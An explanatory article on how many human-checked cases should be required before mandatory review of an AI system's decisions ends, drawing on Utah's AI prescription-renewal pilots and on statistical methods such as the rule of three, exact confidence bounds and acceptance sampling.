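# How many labelled cases an AI needs before human review of its decisions can stop

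## What it means to end human review of an AI task

Mandatory review requires a person to check every decision an AI system makes in some line of work, usually before the decision takes effect. Companies and public bodies adopt it when a system is new and nobody knows how often it goes wrong. They seldom mean to keep it permanently, because checking takes much of the labour they hoped to save. Release is the end of mandatory review, either for a whole kind of decision or for part of it. The usual evidence for release is a number of past decisions that people have checked, and contracts have begun to include such numbers. Utah's agreements with companies whose AI renews prescriptions, for example, state how many patients must pass through the system before doctors stop reading every case.

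### One task, three stages

A group of clinics might install an AI system to handle requests for more blood-pressure tablets. Each patient already takes the drug on a doctor's prescription and wants another ninety days at the same dose. The system reads the medical record, asks the patient a few questions, and either approves the renewal or passes the request to a doctor. These renewals form a task category, meaning a defined kind of decision that the clinics either keep under human review or release from it as a whole.

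If the clinics put every drug in one category, they reach any given count sooner, but 290 easy renewals can then hide how the AI handles the ten that involve a blood thinner. Accounts of Utah's first pilot differ on whether drugs are counted separately. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review a separate quota for each class of medication. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets one quota of patients for the whole list of drugs.

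At first, the AI proposes prescription renewals, and a doctor reads each one and decides whether it goes to a pharmacy. An error that the doctor catches wastes a few minutes. The doctor's verdict also turns the AI's decision into a labelled case, meaning one that has been judged right or wrong. A later outcome can also label a case, for instance when a patient is hospitalized because the renewed dose was too strong.

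Some months later, the clinics let the AI renew prescriptions before a doctor checks them, and a doctor reviews every renewal at the end of each week. The clinics collect labelled cases as fast as before, and the doctors work the same hours. Patients get their tablets sooner, but when a renewal is wrong, the doctor must now ring a patient who may have been taking the wrong tablets for five days.

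Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considers a decision to have "meaningful human involvement" only if a suitably trained person with authority to change it looks at it before anyone applies it. Spot checks do not suffice, according to its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). So once the clinics move to checking afterwards, each renewal becomes a solely automated decision, however thorough the weekly reading. The law permits such decisions under certain conditions, which can include the patient's explicit consent when health records are involved. The European Union's AI Act has a different test, at least as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14. It requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. Neither test depends on how many past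 decisions were right.

In the last stage the AI acts and doctors check only an audit sample, the fraction of decisions that people still read after release. Suppose the clinics handle 1,000 renewals a month and a doctor reads 5% of them, or fifty. If the system gets one renewal in 200 wrong, five wrong renewals go out each month and the doctor reads one of them about every four months. The sample therefore does little for any single patient, but it is useful for showing the clinics problems they did not think to look for. For this reason, *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for business systems, recommends reading a representative sample of all outputs whatever the automated quality scores are.

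Release in the strict sense happens when an audit sample replaces the weekly check of everything, because only then do some decisions go unread. The patient lost protection against a wrong renewal one step earlier, when the weekly check began. People who argue about "ending review" may mean either step, so it helps to ask which.

Doctors still see some requests after release. The system can hand over a request when the record is unclear, and the clinics can list situations that always go to a person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, describes both routes, along with a third in which the software coordinating the agents triggers a review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. All three depend on a person or some software recognising that a case needs attention. By ending mandatory review, the clinics give up a check that doesn't depend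 on this.

### What a bare count leaves open

Suppose the clinics' medical director announces that review will end after 300 labelled cases. Taken literally, this means review would end even if the system got all 300 wrong.

A failure is an AI decision that is wrong by the standard the rule uses, and people have to choose that standard. If the AI approves a prescription renewal and the reviewing doctor notes that she would have asked for a blood test first, one clinic may record a failure and another a difference of style. People also have to decide whether to count it as a failure when the AI refers a request that any doctor would have approved at a glance, and the patient waits for no reason. Utah's AI office called such overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system but granted that less of it would improve access to care, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with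 AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a survey of research on running AI systems in practice, notes that reviewers may interpret both correctness and acceptable risk differently. If two doctors label cases by different standards, their cases can't be combined into one count.

The director must also say how many failures the 300 cases may contain, and whether the clinics will start again from zero, extend the count or give up on release if the doctors find more than that. In *Statistical accuracy*, part of its guidance, the ICO asks organisations to write target accuracy rates and tolerances for error into the test plan, and to have senior managers sign off the results before the system goes live. It is better to write the limit down early, because a manager who already knows that the doctors found five failures will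 be tempted to set it at five.

The tolerable failure rate is the highest long-run share of failures that those responsible will accept without review. Statistics can't supply this rate, because it depends on a judgment about what a failure does to a patient and how often doctors get the same renewals wrong, among other things. A clinic might accept one wrong renewal in 100 for a skin cream but only one in 2,000 for a blood thinner. For the skin cream, 300 cases without a failure are strong evidence that the system doesn't fail at twice the accepted rate, because a system that fails once in 50 cases would get through 300 without a failure only about twice in a thousand attempts. The same result is weak evidence for the blood thinner, since a system that fails once in 1,000 cases, also twice the accepted rate, would achieve it about three times in four.

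A rule's confidence level describes these chances. Labelled cases are only a sample, and a system can do better on them than it does overall. A rule with 95% confidence would release at most one in twenty of the systems whose true failure rate is above the tolerable one. The chance that a system which passes is sound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how common bad systems are among those considered for release. That can't be determined from one system's labelled cases.

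### False release and needless review

A rule for ending review can go wrong in two ways. It can end review of a category whose true failure rate is above the tolerable rate, which is called a false release, or it can continue review of a system that was already good enough.

A false release harms the people the decisions concern, and the harm can last a long time because the clinics now read only a small part of what the system does. It can also build up over many decisions, none of which looks like an accident on its own. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), objecting to the state's first pilot, warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years.

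Needless review wastes money and doctors' time, and makes patients wait longer for drugs they should have. Doctronic, the company in that pilot, argued in its proposal to the state that manual renewals also take up the time of pharmacists, who have to chase doctors about expired prescriptions. Doctronic sells the alternative, but the complaint is a common one. Needless review may also make the reviewing worse. *Agent-Native Applications* cites evidence that review quality can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. A doctor who has approved 2,000 sound renewals in a row will probably read the next one less carefully than the first.

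For a given number of labelled cases, a rule that makes one mistake less likely makes the other more likely. The table shows this for clinics that will tolerate one failure in 100 cases, comparing a bad system that fails once in 50 with a sound one that fails once in 1,000. The percentages assume that every label is correct and that failures occur at random.

| Rule for release | Chance of releasing the bad system | Chance of keeping the sound system under review |
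|---|---|---|
| No failure in 300 cases | 0.2% | 26% |
| At most 1 failure in 300 cases | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| At most 5 failures in 300 cases | 44% | under 0.01% |
| At most 4 failures in 1,000 cases | under 0.01% | 0.4% |

Only the strictest of the three 300-case rules provides 95% confidence at this tolerable error rate, and it would keep a sound system under human review about one time in four. Labelling 1,000 cases lowers both this risk and the risk of ending review of an unsound system, but it takes more than three times the work. The best rule depends on how bad each mistake would be, so a clinic that renews skin creams might reasonably choose a different rule from one that renews blood thinners.

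Researchers who design such systems often try to direct doctors' limited time to where it helps most. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, simulated decisions in batches of 10,000 and looked for the way to divide the work between human and machine that gives the most correct results for a given amount of review. They report ranges in which additional review improves the results very little. However, they assume that reviewers never err and that the system estimates its own reliability exactly, so the simulations show the general relationship between review and accuracy, not how much review real clinics could drop.

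### Labels for tuning and labels for testing

The clinics can use a labelled case either to improve the system or to measure how often the finished system fails, but not both. To improve the system, engineers can use labelled cases to retrain it, rewrite its instructions or choose a confidence cutoff above which its decisions go unreviewed. The cases used to choose a cutoff make up a calibration set.

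Suppose the doctors find six failures in the 300 cases. The engineers read all six, fix the cause of each, and run the improved system over the same 300 requests, this time without a failure. The system may well be better, but a clean result was almost certain whatever its real failure rate, because the engineers worked on it until those six requests came out right. Any kind of failure that didn't appear among the 300 is as frequent as before. The result can mislead without anyone cheating, or even reading the cases. If the engineers try ten versions on the same 300 requests and keep the one with the fewest failures, part of its lead is luck that won't carry over to next month's patients. Statisticians can correct for choosing among a few cutoffs listed in advance by widening the margin, but they have no comparable correction for engineers who have studied the failures and rebuilt the system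 around them.

Medical regulators therefore ask for separate sets. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is non-binding guidance for makers of AI medical devices. A summary by the law firm King & Spalding describes test data as independent of the training and tuning data and generally drawn from several other sites. Developers often say "validation" when they mean tuning, but the agency uses the word to mean confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, according to *FDA issues draft guidance*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. If a company says it "validated" its system on 5,000 cases, it may have used them for testing or only for tuning.

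While the clinics' doctors read every renewal, they produce the corrections that engineers most want to learn from, but each correction the engineers use leaves one fewer case to count towards ending review. After a change to the system the clinics need fresh cases, and the ICO likewise asks organisations to test a retrained system on new data. Anyone who sets a rule of "300 labelled cases" should state whether it means 300 in all or 300 since the last change.

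### Who argues for what

There are five main positions on how much evidence should end mandatory review. State officials and the companies that sign agreements with them tend to favour a fixed quota, usually a round number of reviewed cases, after which checking is reduced. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a Utah pilot for acne medicines that follows this pattern. Statisticians and safety engineers prefer to calculate the number of cases from a tolerable failure rate. Specialists in sequential testing, a branch of statistics with roots in factory inspection, prefer to assess the evidence as each case arrives and end review when it is strong enough. Many machine-learning researchers, including Muric and Minton, would end review only for cases in which the system is confident and leave the rest to people. The fifth position,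 that no number of cases is enough, has its firmest supporters in the professions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board regards the oversight of refills as a task for licensed practitioners, and John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts, as much on evidence as on principle, that AI tools can meet the standard required to practise medicine on their own.

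## The case for a fixed quota of reviewed cases

Utah writes its fixed quotas into regulatory mitigation agreements. In these contracts the state promises not to enforce certain licensing rules against a company for a limited time, usually twelve months, and the company promises to follow a safety plan that includes the quota. The Utah Department of Commerce called each agreement a controlled test in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a reply to the state's medical licensing board. The state also stresses that signing an agreement doesn't mean it endorses the product.

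### Why regulators and companies like a preset number

A preset number of reviewed cases lets a pilot start before anyone knows who will use the system or how it will fail. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) relied on this point in a May memorandum about Doctronic, arguing that nobody can yet describe with confidence how safe and effective AI renewals are among real patients, partly because patients choose whether to use the system. People who ask an AI to renew a prescription may be healthier than most, or they may have no regular doctor and years of missing records. Engineers can test a system on thousands of old cases and still not know which of these groups will use it. The office concluded that the value of the pilot's data would probably outweigh the limited remaining risk.

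Nolla Health, the company in Utah's acne pilot, makes a similar argument. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. He still called the first hundred live patients "really critically important".

The quota also limits how many people an untested system can affect. Until doctors have reviewed 250 of Doctronic's patients, no renewal should reach a pharmacy without a doctor's approval. Suppose the AI misreads patients' photographs of their pill bottles and gets the dose wrong for one patient in twenty. Doctors would see about a dozen wrong doses among those 250 patients and could stop each renewal. When the licensing board called for the pilot's suspension, a Doctronic spokesperson pointed to "physician oversight of every prescription in the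 first phase", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

Outsiders can check a quota without knowing statistics. Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor and the AI agreed. A journalist or a member of the licensing board who obtains these reports can add up the reviewed cases and compare the total with the quota in the contract.

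Companies want to know how much reviewing they will have to pay for. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors. It probably loses money on any renewal that a doctor reads with care, so it would struggle to budget for review with no set end. Fixing the number of cases in advance also makes it harder for either the company or the regulator to change when review ends. A company that could end review whenever its results looked good would sometimes do so after a lucky month, and a regulator under public criticism could keep asking for another hundred cases.

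The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also compares the pilot with ordinary medicine, describing clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. If the AI only has to match this standard, checking a modest number of cases may seem enough. But the office conceded that pharmacists usually talk to patients face to face, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have.

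### The Doctronic agreement

Utah officials and Doctronic signed their agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The quota comes from Doctronic's proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to the agreement and made binding. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must review every decision before a renewal goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards, so these patients lose the protection of a prior check. The review of every decision ends after 1,250 patients, and doctors then read between 5% and 10% of renewals each month.

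While doctors review every case, they assess the AI's final decision and also whether it took an accurate medication history, screened properly for drug interactions, and asked good questions about symptoms. Some other checks continue after the switch to sampling. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor, and a language model checks every conversation for errors. Doctors also study the referred cases each quarter and review the whole system once a year, although the agreement lasts only twelve months, so the yearly review can happen only once.

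The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase. For the first 250 patients, they are the share of requests the AI approves, the share of its decisions that doctors agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Later the company also tracks how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, how satisfied patients are, and how long a renewal takes. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these, so Doctronic can meet its quota whatever the doctors find.

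The agreement also sets no number of failures that would bring back full review. If doctors found three dangerous renewals in a month after sampling had begun, no clause in the contract would oblige them to read every renewal again. The contract leaves that decision to officials, who can order additional safeguards, demand a plan to fix problems or end the agreement at any time and for any reason. These powers are strong, but they mean that officials decide what counts as a bad result after they have seen it, when the company and its patients may already depend on the service.

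Doctronic may also keep changing the system while doctors work through the quota. Its proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found some of its refusals too cautious, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This may well improve the system, but the new version would approve some requests that the old one would have passed to a doctor, and these are probably harder than average. The agreement doesn't restart the count after such a change, so the 250 patients' renewals could come from several versions of the system.

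### One quota for 192 drugs

Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported a separate quota of 250 prescriptions for each medication class, and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article about the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the same figure. The list attached to the signed contract has 192 drugs in nine classes, so these accounts imply a total of 2,250 prescriptions, but the contract requires only 250 patients.

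The difference matters most for drugs that can do serious harm. If requests were spread evenly over the list, each drug would have about 1.3 of the 250 patients. The five drugs on the list that prevent blood clots, including apixaban and clopidogrel, would together have six or seven. Real requests will be uneven because some drugs are far more common than others, but the agreement sets no minimum for any drug or class.

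The parties can change the terms in writing, and they may have agreed on a count for each class after signing. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public page about the pilot, the state and the company have made other changes, agreeing to collect less data at first and to concentrate on safety. The office proposed several revisions to the agreement in a May memorandum, but none of them changed the quota.

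The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed other safeguards for the riskiest drugs. It would take flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, off the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a doctor after about 90 days, and have a doctor review their treatment twice a year after that. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a doctor after 60 days and then every quarter. Doctors would keep seeing these patients no matter how many renewals the AI had got right, which is more cautious than setting a separate quota for each class.

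A quota of patients also differs from a quota of decisions. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, said that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. The first 250 patients may therefore produce many more than 250 labelled cases. The extra cases are useful, but doctors learn less from three decisions about one patient than from three decisions about different people, because an error in the one patient's record could affect all three decisions.

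Accounts of the next phase also differ. Under the signed text, doctors review every decision for 1,000 more patients. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will instead sample 10% of cases. If that is now the plan, doctors would review about 100 of those patients' cases, and release in the strict sense would come after 250 patients instead of 1,250.

### Legion Health's pass marks

Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic that uses AI, has a similar agreement with the state. Its system renews prescriptions, such as those for common antidepressants, for stable patients. It can't start a treatment or change a dose, and it must pass a patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, review continues with monthly random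 samples.

Unlike Doctronic, Legion has to reach a stated rate of agreement. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The stricter threshold applies when patients receive their drugs before a doctor reviews the case, which makes sense because a mistake then does more harm. Doctronic would have missed both thresholds, since its doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals its AI recommended in the first five months.

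The summary does not specify what happens if Legion falls short. Suppose doctors disagree with six of the first 250 decisions, an agreement rate of 97.6%. If the company may continue until its overall rate passes 98%, another 51 requests without a disagreement would be enough. If it must start again, it needs at least 250 more. The first rule is much easier to satisfy, and a weak system would pass it more often because it gets a new chance with every case.

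The narrow range of drugs also strengthens the case for Legion's quota. Reviewers see 250 requests for similar drugs from patients with similar conditions, so a pooled count is better evidence about each drug than it is for Doctronic's list, which runs from asthma inhalers to eye drops. However, the public may have trouble finding the pass marks. *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page explaining the pilot to patients, gives both counts but omits the marks.

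### The pilots of October 2026

Utah announced three more medical pilots on 5 October 2026. Nolla's system goes beyond renewals by deciding on a first prescription after analysing photographs of the patient's face. According to KSL, doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and roughly the next 500 patients' afterwards, and oversight then becomes lighter. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, which cites the agreement, adds that two doctors must approve each prescription in the opening stage, which lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients.

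A minimum period is a sensible addition to a quota. A popular app could sign up 100 patients in a weekend, before anyone knew whether the creams had worked or irritated their skin. Nolla's patients report their progress every week, so in four weeks the doctors can learn something about results as well as the AI's reasoning.

Nolla's quota is less than half of Doctronic's, even though starting a treatment usually requires more judgment than continuing one. This is probably because mistakes do less harm. The system can't prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug with serious side effects. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, called acne "comparatively low risk", according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

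August AI, another of the new participants, will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults. Its list has about 148 drugs, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Prescribers review refills before patients receive them at first, and afterwards in later phases. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary of the agreements by the law firm Holland & Knight, doesn't include a required number of cases for either stage. It also doesn't include one for Expect Fitness, whose AI drafts exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems, with physical therapists reviewing the plans at the start.

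| Pilot | Review before the decision takes effect | Review of every case afterwards | Pass mark | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: renewals of about 190 common drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | None | Doctors read 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health: renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% | Monthly random sample |
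| Nolla Health: new acne prescriptions | At least 100 patients, over four weeks | About 500 patients | None reported | Monthly checks |
| August AI: renewals of about 148 drugs | Yes, no count reported | In later phases, no count reported | None reported | Not reported |

The state has also changed who takes part in these decisions. The licensing board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the parties signed it. Boyd said board members helped develop the Nolla pilot, and the state has since formed a joint working group with the board. Outside evaluators will help oversee the new pilots, according to KPCW. This could make a quota without a pass mark safer, because people with no stake in the company would see the results before human review is reduced.

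### How far the pilots have got

Utah announced the Doctronic pilot in January 2026 as a chance to "safely evaluate autonomous AI" (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors were still approving every renewal about seven months later, so no patient had yet received a prescription on the AI's authority alone.

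The slow progress shows a practical weakness of quotas. If Doctronic was still in its first phase because it hadn't yet served 250 patients, it was serving fewer than 36 new patients a month. Officials may have had other reasons to keep the pilot in that phase. But at that pace, Doctronic would need almost three years to reach 1,250 patients, and the agreement lasts twelve months, with one possible extension of up to twelve more. Unless demand grows, the pilot could end before doctors switch to sampling.

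This would also leave the state without much of the evidence it wanted. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and that the disagreements between doctors and the AI carried at most minor-to-moderate risk. It had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. A long first phase protects patients well, but it can't show whether they get their medicines sooner when the AI works without prior approval.

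Doctronic's original term ran until late October 2026, and the company had to request an extension at least 30 days before the end. It is unclear whether the state granted one, or whether Legion has finished its first 250 requests. Nolla couldn't leave its opening stage before November because of its four-week minimum.

### Where the numbers come from

States use preset numbers outside medicine too, but those numbers don't always count the same thing. When Texas began to score written answers in its school tests by computer, the Texas Education Agency relied on about 3,000 answers that people had scored. Engineers used those scores to tune the program to mark as people do, so the figure doesn't show how often the finished program is wrong. People also continued to score about a quarter of the answers, a much larger share than Doctronic's doctors would read.

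California has a mileage requirement for companies that want to put driverless cars on its roads. Regulators can easily verify a mileage total, but nobody marks each mile right or wrong, and a car has few chances to fail on an empty road in good weather. A medical quota also gives an AI few chances to fail if most of the patients are healthy people who want refills of a mild drug. Two companies could each complete 250 cases, with one company's cases much harder than the other's.

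Utah's published documents on Doctronic and Legion contain no calculation behind the figures of 250 and 1,000. The numbers first appear in Doctronic's proposal, without an explanation. Legion then received the same two numbers for a different set of drugs and patients, which suggests the state reused a template. Nolla's smaller figures fit the lower risk of acne creams, but neither the company nor the state has explained why the number should be 100 rather than 50 or 200.

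A regulator could reasonably reply that the quota of 250 is an amount of supervision that a small company can afford and that should expose common faults before they hurt anyone, and that it was never meant to prove the system safe. That defence works for the first step, when doctors stop approving renewals in advance but still read them all soon afterwards. It is weaker for the step to sampling, after which doctors will not see most errors. To judge whether 1,250 patients are enough for that step, officials would have to state how many wrong renewals they would accept. The closest the Utah pilots come to this is Legion's 1% limit on disagreement between doctors and the AI, which does not limit how often a patient may get the wrong drug.

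## The case for deriving the count from a tolerable failure rate

A statistician would start with the tolerable failure rate, which Utah's agreements don't state. Once officials have stated that rate and how confident they want to be that the system fails less often, they can calculate how many labelled cases they need. Until then, the statistician can't tell whether 250 is too many or too few.

### From a failure rate to a number of cases

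A group of clinics will accept one wrong renewal in 100 and wants 95% confidence. It needs enough cases that a system failing at that rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting them all right. If one failure doesn't make another more or less likely, the system's chance of getting n renewals right in a row is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 37% for 100 cases and 13% for 200, and it first drops below 5% at 299. The clinics can therefore end review after 299 cases without a failure.

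The same steps work for any tolerable rate p. The clinics need the smallest n for which

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln(1 − p) reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so n is close to 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, if doctors have checked n cases and found no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

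Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced the rule to a wide medical readership in 1983 with the article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read that an operation has had no complications. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100, although the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

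| Tolerable failure rate | Cases needed without a failure | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

A tolerable rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many cases. Raising the confidence level increases the count less. At a tolerable rate of 1%, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises it from 299 to 459. People who think no count is enough usually have the bottom rows of the table in mind.

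The formula doesn't include the number of patients the system will serve. Clinics that expect 5,000 renewals a year need the same 299 cases as a company that expects five million. The company would do far more harm if it were wrong, so it might reasonably choose a lower tolerable rate.

For Doctronic, 250 cases without a failure would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate, and 1,250 would give 0.24%, or about one wrong renewal in 400. Utah has since changed the rule so that each medication group moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must still approve each move.

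Separate counts are an improvement for the riskier drugs. If the groups match the contract's nine classes, pooling their 2,250 prescriptions with no failures would give an upper bound of 0.13% on the failure rate, but only for the average prescription. If each group is counted separately and has no failures, each gets its own upper bound of 1.2%.

Separate counts also give a company more chances to pass by luck. If the AI failed at exactly the tolerable rate in all nine groups, and each group were tested at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one would pass is 37%. Officials who want 95% confidence about the whole list must use a stricter test for each group.

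### When doctors find some failures

A system that is good enough will still fail sometimes, so a practical rule has to allow for some failures. At a tolerable rate of 1%, the clinics can accept one failure if they check 473 cases, or two if they check 628. They have to choose a rule before they start. If they plan to check 299 cases and accept no failures, then find one and extend the test to 473, a system at the tolerable rate has two ways to pass, and its chance of release rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Sequential methods, which the next position relies on, correct for this.

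For results that don't match a planned count, statisticians use the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. They take the number of failures the doctors found and ask how high the true failure rate could be before a result at least this good would have less than a 5% chance. In symbols, if doctors found k failures in n cases, the upper bound is the rate p at which

P(at most k failures in n cases) = 0.05.

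With k = 0, this is the equation used for the table above. It has no simple solution when there are one or more failures, but a computer can solve it by trying values of p.

The simpler formula in many textbooks adds a margin on both sides of the observed rate. If doctors find no failures, the margin is zero, which wrongly implies that the system is certain to be perfect. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns medical researchers that they cannot apply the common approximate methods when they have seen no adverse events. The formula is also inaccurate when failures are few. For four failures in 250 cases, it gives an upper bound of 2.9%, while the exact bound is 3.6%.

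The exact bound is slightly too cautious. Doctors count failures in whole numbers, so no pass mark gives a false-release risk of exactly 5%, and the method uses one with a somewhat lower risk. This requires extra cases, which Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) consider worthwhile in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, because the approximations can suggest samples that are too small.

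### What Legion's pass marks imply

Legion Health's two pass marks are the best place to try these methods. In the summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, they are above 98% agreement and then above 99%. The calculation below simplifies by treating every disagreement as a failure, although the doctor may be the one who is wrong.

If doctors disagree with Legion on four of the first 250 requests, Legion passes the first stage with an observed disagreement rate of 1.6%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 3.6%. Legion can pass the second stage with nine disagreements in 1,000, for an upper bound of about 1.6%. So a company can pass the "98%" stage with a true agreement rate below 97%, and the "99%" stage with a true rate below 99%.

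The chance of passing depends on how good the system really is:

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first stage | Chance of passing the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 4% | 3% | under 0.01% |

A graph of these chances against the true rate is called an operating characteristic curve. The ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the tolerable rate and then drop straight to zero, but only a test of unlimited length could produce it. The curve for Legion's first stage slopes gently. A system with a 2% rate of disagreement, which is the pass mark, passes almost half the time, and one with a 3% rate passes about one time in eight. The second stage has four times as many cases and a much steeper curve.

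Officials who wanted 95% confidence that the true disagreement rate was below 2% could allow only one disagreement in the first 250 requests, not four. For 95% confidence that it was below 1%, they could allow four in the next 1,000, not nine. Even if Legion's true rate were 1%, it would pass the stricter first stage less than a third of the time.

The second mark matters more than the first because most decisions go unread after it. A system has almost no chance of passing both stages if doctors would disagree with 2% of its decisions. If they would disagree with 1%, it has about a 41% chance.

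These figures also assume that Legion gets one attempt at each stage. In its answers to the public, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance, but it doesn't say whether the company may try again with new cases. If Legion could repeat the first stage once, a system with a 3% rate would have a 24% chance of passing instead of 13%.

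### The cost to sound systems

Allowing a few failures in a longer test makes needless review much less likely. If the tolerable failure rate is 1%, a test that requires 299 cases with no failures would keep a system that fails once in 1,000 cases under review about a quarter of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 cases would reduce that to 8%, and allowing two in 628 would reduce it to less than 3%. All three tests give the same protection against releasing a system that fails more than 1% of the time.

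A system only a little better than necessary needs far more evidence. If it fails once in 200 cases, half the tolerable rate, it passes the 299-case test 22% of the time and the 628-case test 39% of the time. To give it a 90% chance of release, the clinics would have to check about 2,550 cases and allow up to 17 failures. So they need a realistic estimate of the system's failure rate before they can choose an efficient test.

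In *How many cases to power an AUC analysis?*, Shrestha and Dahal (2026) make the same point for makers of medical devices. They measure performance by how often a system gives a sick patient a higher score than a healthy one. This measure is 1 for a system that always ranks them correctly and 0.5 for one that guesses. In their main example, a company expects its system to reach 0.93 and has to show with confidence that it reaches at least 0.90. With 250 patients, half of them sick, the company would pass about 42.5% of the time by their quick estimate and about half the time in their simulation. By the quick estimate, the company would need 624 patients for an 80% chance of passing. If it expected its system to reach only 0.91, it would need more than 7,000 patients.

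Shrestha and Dahal sell advice on regulatory submissions, but anyone can check the calculation. By the same calculation, a company with a sound product could pay for hundreds of reviews and still fail a statistical test, which might lead it to prefer a fixed quota with no pass mark.

### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers faced this problem long before software companies did. A buyer of 10,000 fuses can't test every one, because the test destroys the fuse. The buyer tests a sample and accepts the delivery if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. This method is called acceptance sampling, and according to Klie and colleagues, the US military first used it to judge equipment on delivery.

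The buyer and the seller agree on two defect rates. The buyer should nearly always accept a delivery at or below the lower rate, which counts as good, and nearly always reject one at or above the higher rate, which counts as bad. The two sides also agree on the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a good delivery, called the producer's risk, and of accepting a bad one, called the consumer's risk. In the clinics' terms, these are the risks of needless review and of false release. The buyer can use these four numbers to work out the smallest sample needed and the most defects it may contain if the delivery is to be accepted.

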